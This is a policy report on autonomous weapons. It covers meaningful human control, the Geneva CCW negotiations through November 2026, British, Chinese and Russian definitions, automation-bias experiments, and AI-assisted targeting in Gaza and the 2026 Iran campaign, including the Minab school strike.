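The person who launches an attack needs to know what the weapon will treat as a target and what else is nearby. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls this "functional understanding" and describes it as a key part of meaningful control. A commander who launches a radar-hunting drone must know which signals it will attack, but does not need to know how its receiver works.

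Advocates also want limits on area and duration, because a commander may know what will be in a valley for the next half-hour but not for the next week. Finally, the person needs enough time to judge whether to attack and, where possible, a way to intervene afterwards.

Much depends on what counts as one attack. The 40 skeets of a CBU-105 search a small area for a few seconds, so one person can know roughly what is within their reach. Without the limits on area and time, a government could treat a week-long search for tanks across a whole province as one attack, and a commander could meet the requirement by approving it once while knowing almost nothing about the individual strikes.

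### The Red Cross position

In May 2021 the ICRC (2021) recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulate the rest.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The reasoning is mainly legal. The law requires users to aim a weapon at a military objective and limit its effects, which they cannot do if they cannot foresee its behaviour. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons probably "will not know who or what will be struck".

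Every search weapon involves some uncertainty of that kind, so the ban depends on how much is too much. A commander might know from tests that one in ten of a weapon's matches will be a lorry rather than a missile launcher. The commander can predict the average result but not which lorry the weapon will hit or who will be in it. The word "sufficiently" leaves unclear whether this is good enough.

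The ban on targeting people has an ethical basis as well as a legal one. In a 2018 report cited in its 2021 position, the ICRC worried that autonomous weapons would remove human agency from decisions to use force, spread moral responsibility too thinly and violate human dignity. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said they reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This objection applies even when the machine kills the right person, so better sensors would not resolve it.

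The legal argument is that autonomous weapons may mistakenly attack people the law protects, including soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person by raising both hands. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also warns that if anyone develops such weapons, armed groups and criminals might get them, and police forces might use them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

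This line between people and objects is blurry, because most tanks and warships have people inside. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which the ICRC quotes in its notes, that the ethical concerns could extend to military vehicles and buildings with people in them. The dignity argument gives little reason to treat a tank crew differently from the same soldiers on foot, but the legal argument gives a stronger one, since a sensor can usually recognise a tank more reliably than surrender.

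For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants limits on targets, area, duration and the number of strikes. It would allow them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and would require a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off. It would allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only while an armed force is using them. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon programmed to attack the bus might arrive after the soldiers had got off.

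### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a definition of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action if they can respond to reasons and the action comes from their own way of making decisions. Their definition has two conditions and applies to the whole system, including the people and procedures around the machine.

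The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If a good reason not to attack arises, the system should behave differently. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects.

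The Mark 24 homing torpedo of 1943 tracked its users' reasons only indirectly. They wanted to sink U-boats and spare friendly vessels, but the torpedo responded only to noise and depth. Its depth limit and the rule against dropping it near friendly escorts usually made up for this, and both count towards tracking because the definition covers the whole system. Tracking would still have failed if an Allied submarine had been below the depth limit, because the torpedo would have attacked it.

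The tracing condition was easier to satisfy. An aircrew would meet it if they knew that the torpedo followed any propeller and accepted responsibility for where they dropped it. They could meet it even when tracking failed, because their knowledge did not enable the torpedo to recognise friendly vessels.

A radar-hunting drone such as the Harpy has more ways to fail at tracking, because a radar's signal doesn't change if a family shelters nearby or a ceasefire begins during the flight. The commander can make up for this by sending the drone only over empty desert and for a short time, so that few reasons to stop the attack are likely to arise. Over a city, the same drone would fail to respond to many such reasons.

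The drone can fail the tracing condition because knowledge about it is divided among several people. One engineer may know how the drone classifies signals, an intelligence officer may know which radars are on its list, and the commander may know only that it hunts radars. Tracing requires at least one of them to understand enough about both the drone and its likely effects. That person must also understand that they are responsible, which is harder for an engineer who finished work on the software years earlier.

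The two conditions do not require a person to watch the weapon. A torpedo that nobody can recall may meet both, and an officer's approval of every target may satisfy neither if the officer does not understand the software. This makes the theory more useful than a rule about who is in the loop, but it leaves open how closely a weapon must track reasons and whose reasons matter. The commander has reasons to destroy the radar, for example, but the people living next to it have reasons to oppose a strike that could kill them.

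### The American objection

American officials have long argued that the phrase "meaningful human control" confuses control with judgment. An operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex, using hardly any judgment. A commander could also use judgment by giving up some control. A homing missile steers itself, so the pilot has less control over it than over an unguided bomb aimed by eye, but it is more likely to hit what the pilot intended.

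They also worry that a treaty would condemn weapons that most armed forces accept. If control means choosing each target, Phalanx in automatic mode would not meet the requirement. If it means being able to stop the weapon until impact, artillery shells and many ordinary missiles would not meet it.

Advocates reply that they have never considered a reflex meaningful control, and that a person can control an attack without steering the weapon. On this view, a gunner controls a shell by knowing roughly where it will land and what is there. Phalanx could meet this standard because it protects one ship, under supervision, against incoming missiles, which are military by nature. The reply works for most existing weapons, though not necessarily all. A Harpy can search for hours without anyone watching, and whether it meets the standard would depend on the limits a treaty set.

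The reply also makes the two standards look more alike. "Meaningful" is as vague as the American "appropriate", and both sides accept that the human role must vary with the circumstances. They still disagree about what a state can demand beyond a commander's sincere decision. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. A commander who honestly but wrongly believed a valley was empty might meet that standard. Under a control standard, it would also matter whether the commander had enough information to know, and whether anyone had limited what the weapon could do if the belief was wrong.

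Some delegations also objected that concepts such as human control do not appear in the existing law of war. Pakistan answered that states should instead ask whether the safeguards could deal with the problems of this century.

### From the first talks to a draft

States have discussed these questions in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol bans blinding lasers, and supporters of new rules want another for autonomous weapons. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a protocol.

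In 2016 states set up a Group of Governmental Experts, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. States failed to agree on new rules at a 2021 review conference after opposition from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK.

The talks became more concrete in 2023, when the member states told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a binding treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about which to adopt could work on the same text. In 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft that he called the "rolling text" and kept revising.

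The November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. This wording combined language from both sides, but delegations were still debating its meaning at the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

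At that session, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the draft. Later that year, 156 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution that anticipated negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). By the end of the March 2026 session, more than 70 countries were ready to negotiate from the draft, after a group of African states and others joined, Varella reports. The vote and the longer list showed where most governments stood, but the consensus rule still applied and neither could override it.

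### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group had until 4 September 2026 to finish. The draft it considered that summer no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, as the December 2025 version had. It also didn't ban targeting people, and the ICRC asked states to add both restrictions. The draft still prohibited using a weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It called for human judgement and control, with four sets of practical measures, and required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

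Human Rights Watch (2026) warned during the final session that anything weaker than this draft would undo years of progress. The group adopted a weaker text by consensus on the last day. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week. Brazil said the final text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and no longer clearly prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Panama regretted the loss of some of the practical guidance on human control.

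The agreed report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, which the group had never managed to do before. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, had described it as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The agreed report also confirms that the law of war applies, and it contains prohibitions, regulations, and measures on risk and accountability.

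The report's wording on the human role was a compromise. The summer draft had "human judgement and control", while the agreed text has "control and human judgment". The new order lets readers take "human" to describe only the judgment, which would suit a government that rejected "human control" in March. France, however, told the later meeting that the report reaffirms human control over these weapons. Italy said people could exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", and a commander who sets limits before launch could claim to exercise them indirectly. Turkey held that the phrase creates no new legal standard, according to a United Nations transcript of the expert session.

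The United States praised the result and singled out the paragraphs on control and human judgment. Human Rights Watch, despite its earlier warning, accepted it as a sufficient basis for starting negotiations. Its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the text did not fully reflect the progress states had made. Campaigners had a practical reason to accept it, because without an agreed text the November review conference would have had much less to build on.

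### The decision of 21 November 2026

The September meeting had already shown how governments were likely to divide. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa were among those that wanted the conference to order negotiations. New Zealand and Brazil said renewing the old discussions would not be enough. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted human control in principle but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

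The United States wanted several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical issues and voluntary exchanges about each state's practices. India also preferred further discussion and did not want the talks to stigmatise new technology. France was willing to negotiate but would accept a different mandate if everyone could agree on it. China asked only for a mandate acceptable to all.

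Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. After hours of argument over a few words, the talks ended past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

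ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. This commits them to work on rules, but not to adopt any. They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, or settle the older disputes over weapons that target people and over how much control a person must have.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". One diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters the outcome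 was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

Some observers and former officers think states should consider negotiating in another forum where no single government could block a treaty. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. In September, Singapore warned that a treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly be effective without the states most able to build and use them. Supporters of such a treaty can answer that it might still stigmatise the weapons and restrain the many other countries that could buy them. That argument is stronger for small attack drones, which many countries can make or import, than for the missile defences of a few large navies.

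## Definitions that leave existing weapons out: Britain, China and Russia

A government can support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving anything up if it defines them narrowly enough. The American definition covers any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, including some that armed forces have owned for decades. Britain, China and Russia have each put forward definitions that few or no existing weapons meet. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a House of Lords inquiry that disputes over whether to define the weapons broadly or narrowly had often frustrated progress in the international talks. Tom Watts, who co-wrote the study of air defences with Ingvild Bode, thought the disagreement reflected what each party saw as its own interests (*Written Evidence (AIW0014)*).

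### Britain: a machine that understands orders

British doctrine distinguished autonomous from automated systems in the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), which revisited terminology the ministry had introduced the year before. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and able to choose its own way of achieving what its commander wanted. Such machines would "in effect, be self-aware" and would understand a situation as well as a person does. No aircraft in service or in development met this definition. Everything else was "automated", meaning that it followed preset rules and was predictable to anyone who knew them. Even a drone that flew its whole mission without human intervention was classed as "fully automated" rather than autonomous.

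An aircraft counted as automated, however complex its rules, as long as someone could show that it followed them and did not understand the situation as a human would. This definition works for a torpedo that turns towards the louder side, but it is harder to apply to software that has learned to recognise a tank from thousands of photographs. Such software fits neither category. It is not autonomous because it does not understand a commander's intent, and it does not meet the definition of "automated" because nobody can list the rules it follows or reliably predict its answer to a new picture.

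The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) kept the definition and stated that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". It added that no such weapons existed or were likely to for many years, if at all. Under the definition, Phalanx, which can fire by itself, counted as automated rather than autonomous, and the ministry stressed that a person always sets the limits within which such a weapon operates.

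The doctrine did require British weapons, including automated ones, to remain under human control. The ministry reasoned that someone would have to supervise an armed aircraft throughout a long mission in a complex setting, so the aircraft would need a two-way data link, though not necessarily a continuous one. That is stricter than the American directive, which allows officials to approve a search weapon that nobody can contact after launch.

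Critics focused on the promise not to develop autonomous weapons. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* argued that a "narrow and futuristic definition" undermined that promise. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported in April 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments, and asked ministers to bring it into line. That July, Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) found "some welcome flexibility" in a new ministry paper on how people and machines work together, and partly credited the committee for it.

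### Britain since 2022: "context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) replaced the test of what the machine understands with a requirement for human involvement. Weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. For example, the ministry said that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react.

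UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, welcomed the removal of the "sci-fi-esque" language but thought the new policy lacked detail. The ministry's AI ethics panel included Richard Moyes, who helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, but the panel had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

The 2022 test applies to existing weapons but may not restrict them much. Someone always sets some limits, if only by loading a list of targets and choosing where to launch, so almost any weapon could pass unless officials decide that its context calls for more. The UK Ministry of Defence makes that decision case by case. In *JSP 936 Part 1*, its November 2024 rules for military AI, it concluded that it could not draw up a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It also based its policy on "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, but it relies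 on human involvement appropriate to the context instead of the fixed limits that many campaigners want.

The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that ministers began in 2026 to reconsider even the principle that people must always choose the targets, and that some officials wanted to make the human role optional. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that machines might choose targets themselves in exceptional cases. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) repeats one official's argument that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop."

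But the 2022 policy never required a person to choose each target. A weapon that picks its own targets within limits an officer has set already complies if the ministry considers those limits enough. Making human involvement optional would change the policy, which calls weapons without it unacceptable.

The government's Defence Investment Plan followed on 30 June 2026. The only account of its wording found for this report comes from an aviation website. *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (MiGFlug, 2026) says that at least some future weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. If that is accurate, the plan may go no further than the 2022 policy allows. Britain has since changed government, and *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says the new government has "doubled down" on military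 AI. In November, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raised the practical objection, on behalf of the charity Action on Armed Violence, that the ministry does not record civilian harm properly. Without proper records, it would be hard to tell whether the level of human involvement had been appropriate.

### China: five characteristics

China submitted its definition to the Geneva talks in April 2018. As quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post about a journal article, it has five parts:

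- **Lethality:** the weapon carries a large enough payload to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effects:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

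Lawfare called this a very narrow description with many exclusions. The paper did not endorse a ban, but within days the Chinese delegation called for one.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, meaning those with all five characteristics in the definition, and regulate "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, but people would have to be able to suspend them at any time, and their use would have to follow the law of war. Each country would choose its own measures for regulating them.

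Because a weapon needs all five characteristics to fall under the ban, a developer can avoid it by removing one, for example by adding a working stop command. One of the five is indiscriminate effects, and the law of war already forbids a weapon that its users cannot direct at a military target, so the proposal would prohibit very little that is lawful today.

To count as acceptable under China's definition, a weapon must be one that people can suspend at any time. A torpedo that nobody can recall does not meet this condition, and neither do many ordinary missiles. They are not unacceptable either, because they do not learn, so they fall into a large gap between the two categories. China has not filled this gap in its more recent statements. Its November *Working paper* (2025) supports the Geneva talks and decisions by consensus but offers no new definition.

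### Russia: no munitions and no new rules

Russia opposed new rules before it settled on its present definition. In November 2017 it said it would not accept any ban, moratorium or regulation, and complained that the discussion lacked working samples of the weapons, according to Defense One (2017).

In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance includes munitions, so the definition excludes torpedoes and missiles. It probably also excludes loitering munitions such as the Harpy and Russia's V2U, which can reportedly choose targets by itself.

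Russia's definition also describes an autonomous weapon as carrying out missions "without any involvement of the operator". But Russia wants a human operator or a higher-level control system to be able to step in and shut the weapon down, and if an operator does so, the mission no longer fits that description. Russia may mean only that the weapon *can* complete a mission alone, but the text is unclear on this point.

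Russia also objects to defining these weapons only by what they do. The American directive and the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, both take that approach. Russia opposes sorting weapons into "good" and "bad" as well, which conflicts with China's two categories. It argues that existing automated systems need no special restrictions, because automation helps them tell targets apart and strike accurately.

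Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" as political and unrelated to law, but it accepts many of the measures that supporters of the phrase ask for, including limits on targets, area and duration, and a way to deactivate the weapon. It would let each state decide which measures to use. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* summarizes Russia's position as holding that people must remain accountable for lethal force and that each state decides how.

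That position makes the lack of an agreed definition convenient. Russia says the lack of one complicates the discussion, and it made the same complaint about military AI in general in a 2025 submission. The Russian Foreign Ministry has also opposed parallel talks elsewhere because it says they could undermine the expert group, where Russia has a veto. Russian objections also helped weaken the mandate that states adopted in Geneva in November 2026, according to a summary of a Guardian report in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Britain had not joined the 50 states that called in October for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

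### Is a narrow ban worth having?

A narrow definition bans only weapons that nobody should want and leaves accepted ones alone. Few governments would give up the guns that protect their ships from missiles, so if a treaty banned every weapon that can select and engage a target, negotiators would have to write exemptions for those guns and argue over each one. With a narrow ban, governments could agree on the worst weapons first. China cites the protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently but lets armies keep lasers for measuring distances and marking targets.

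The laser protocol is a good precedent for writing a narrow ban, but it covered weapons that armies could build and had some reason to use. A weapon that attacks anything, cannot be stopped and changes in ways its makers did not expect would endanger the force that launched it. No sensible commander would ask for one, so governments would give up nothing by promising not to build it. The search weapons that worry campaigners, such as a drone that hunts lorries near a village, would remain legal to develop, and governments could buy them while claiming to support a ban.

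Supporters can reply that a ban is easiest to agree before anyone has the weapon, and that future weapons may meet the definition. This is a better defence of the older British test than of the Chinese one. In 2017 the ministry thought machines that understand a commander's intent were many years away, but AI models can now turn written instructions into a plan and carry it out. A developer could still easily avoid a Chinese-style ban by adding a stop command, however capable the machine became.

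Defining Phalanx as an autonomous weapon would also not ban it, so a broad definition need not mean losing it. The United States defines autonomous weapons broadly and prohibits none of them, while the ICRC wants states to ban some and regulate the rest. A good reason to prefer a broad definition is that it lets negotiators discuss existing weapons without outlawing them, while a narrow one rules out that discussion from the start.

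The table applies three of the definitions to four weapons. In this comparison, an aircrew has dropped the torpedo on a submarine they had found, no other vessel is within range of the torpedo's sensors, and Phalanx is in automatic mode under a sailor's supervision. The hypothetical drone searches for military vehicles, attacks without approval and adjusts its methods as it learns, but an operator can stop it by radio. The British definitions were written for unmanned aircraft, so applying them to the torpedo and the Harpy goes slightly beyond their intended scope.

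| Weapon | United States, 2023 | Britain, 2011 and 2017 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | Semi-autonomous | Automated | Not banned, but not "acceptable" if nobody can stop it |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Automated | Not banned; "acceptable" only if people can suspend it at any time |
| Phalanx | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Automated | Not banned; "acceptable" if used lawfully |
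| Self-adapting armed drone | Autonomous | Autonomous only if it understands higher-level intent; otherwise unclear, because its behaviour may be unpredictable | Not banned; no longer "acceptable" if jamming cuts the link |

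## Does approving a machine's proposal count as a human decision?

An officer's approval is not a safeguard if the officer would have approved anything the software proposed. Yet nearly every position in this debate treats a person's approval as some kind of safeguard.

Defenders of current practice say that approval involves several people. Global Security Review describes analysts who verify the intelligence, lawyers who review the strike and a commander who makes the final decision. David Deptula, a retired American general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. But a program that officially only supports a small staff may still determine most of the outcomes if it sends them more proposals than they can examine. How much people control the outcomes therefore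 depends largely on how often they catch a machine's mistakes, and on what helps them do so.

### Two ways to misuse advice

Hawley found automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, in the Patriot units. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that this bias can persist even when other information contradicts the machine's output. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. An officer who approves a strike on a farmer's lorry because the software labelled it a launcher makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a real launcher because the software did not flag it makes an error of omission.

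People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice despite having good evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are. Training officers only to distrust software may therefore replace the first kind of error with the second.

Experience does not reliably protect against automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research on mammograms in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, but it cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

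### Experiments with aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested how people use advice in a simple military task. They asked 9,000 adults to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. The participants came in equal numbers from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

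Participants began with five practice rounds, learning after each whether their answer was right. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong.

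Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, which the researchers measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more knowledge. The results for people with the most background are based on a small group, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

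These percentages measure reliance, not error, because about half of the advice was right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later tested people closer to those who will do this work. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

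Both groups were less careful than those shares suggest, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for skill, age, sex and views of AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference.

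Military training may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, about 45 per cent of those invited, and they scored 77 per cent in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The surveys also took place in different years, 2022 and 2025, and chatbots were spreading in between.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias. That figure looks doubtful, because the researchers describe counting only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, yet their calculation includes 516 cadet trials, and cadets received AI advice in only about 520 of the easier rounds. Many of the "rejections" may therefore come from cadets who already had the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept it. The paper also cites Iran Air Flight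 655 as a case of aversion because Aegis had supposedly recognised an airliner, but Aegis could not recognise airliners.

Both experiments probably make approval look safer than it would be in a command post. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. Real targeting software should also be right far more often than half the time, which can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

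### Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news site, on a system called Lavender. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target, mainly to make sure it was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

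The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues accept that Israel used Lavender to generate recommendations, but consider the claim that approval took seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. The 20-second figure and the one-in-ten error rate therefore remain allegations from anonymous officers, and the army disputes the substance of the first.

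If officers rushed their checks, the failure happened at approval, but commanders had already decided how many wrong names would reach the officers if they accepted a low level of confidence. Either way, more time would have helped only if the officers had used it to look at evidence of whether the target was a fighter, because a man wrongly marked as one would pass a check that the target was male whether it took 20 seconds or an hour.

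Suppose one in ten proposals is wrong and the errors are independent. If an officer approves all 50 proposals in a batch, the chance that at least one is a mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent.

### Maven and language models in the war with Iran

The United States used AI extensively to choose targets in its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to attack them. Maven, from the software company Palantir, combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

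Before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people to do this, while the original cell had needed more than 2,000. Software can do much of that work faster and perhaps better, but the larger staff also had more people who could notice that something was wrong.

Maven also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, a company then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. A source familiar with its use told The Independent that Claude helped personnel understand large volumes of intelligence reports more quickly, and that people, not Claude, decided which targets to strike. Even if that is accurate, a reader can check a summary thoroughly only by going back to the reports, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now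 Institute, a research organisation, doubts that people who double-check such a model will catch every mistake.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI and said that people make the final decisions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. Outsiders have had little means of checking this. When asked whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said, "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. It is well established that AI proposed and ranked targets in this campaign, but nobody has published how long officers spent on each proposal or how many they turned down.

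### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. The school shared a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base, and officers at Central Command had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also found that the school was on the target list, probably because of an intelligence error, so the missile seems to have hit the location its planners chose.

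Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. Associated Press (2026) reported that by early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings. Independent investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April. In a CNN report republished by the television station KEYT, an official blamed the delay on the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

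Three of CNN's anonymous sources also alleged that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two said senior commanders did so for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). The findings that could confirm or refute these claims remain unpublished.

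It is even less certain whether AI contributed. In March, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* described AI's role in the decision as unclear. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a September Bloomberg report that officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review had named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. The headline goes too far, because this was reportedly the view of some officials and the Pentagon has not published any such conclusion. Maven was widely used in the campaign, but that does not show that it proposed this target.

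Under either allegation, someone approved a strike on a school without finding out what the building was. If CNN's sources are right, the software prompted people to check and they overrode it, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. Bloomberg's sources instead allege that officers relied on AI for work that human analysts might have done more carefully. Both allegations could be true, since a staff in a hurry may accept a program's targets and dismiss its warnings.

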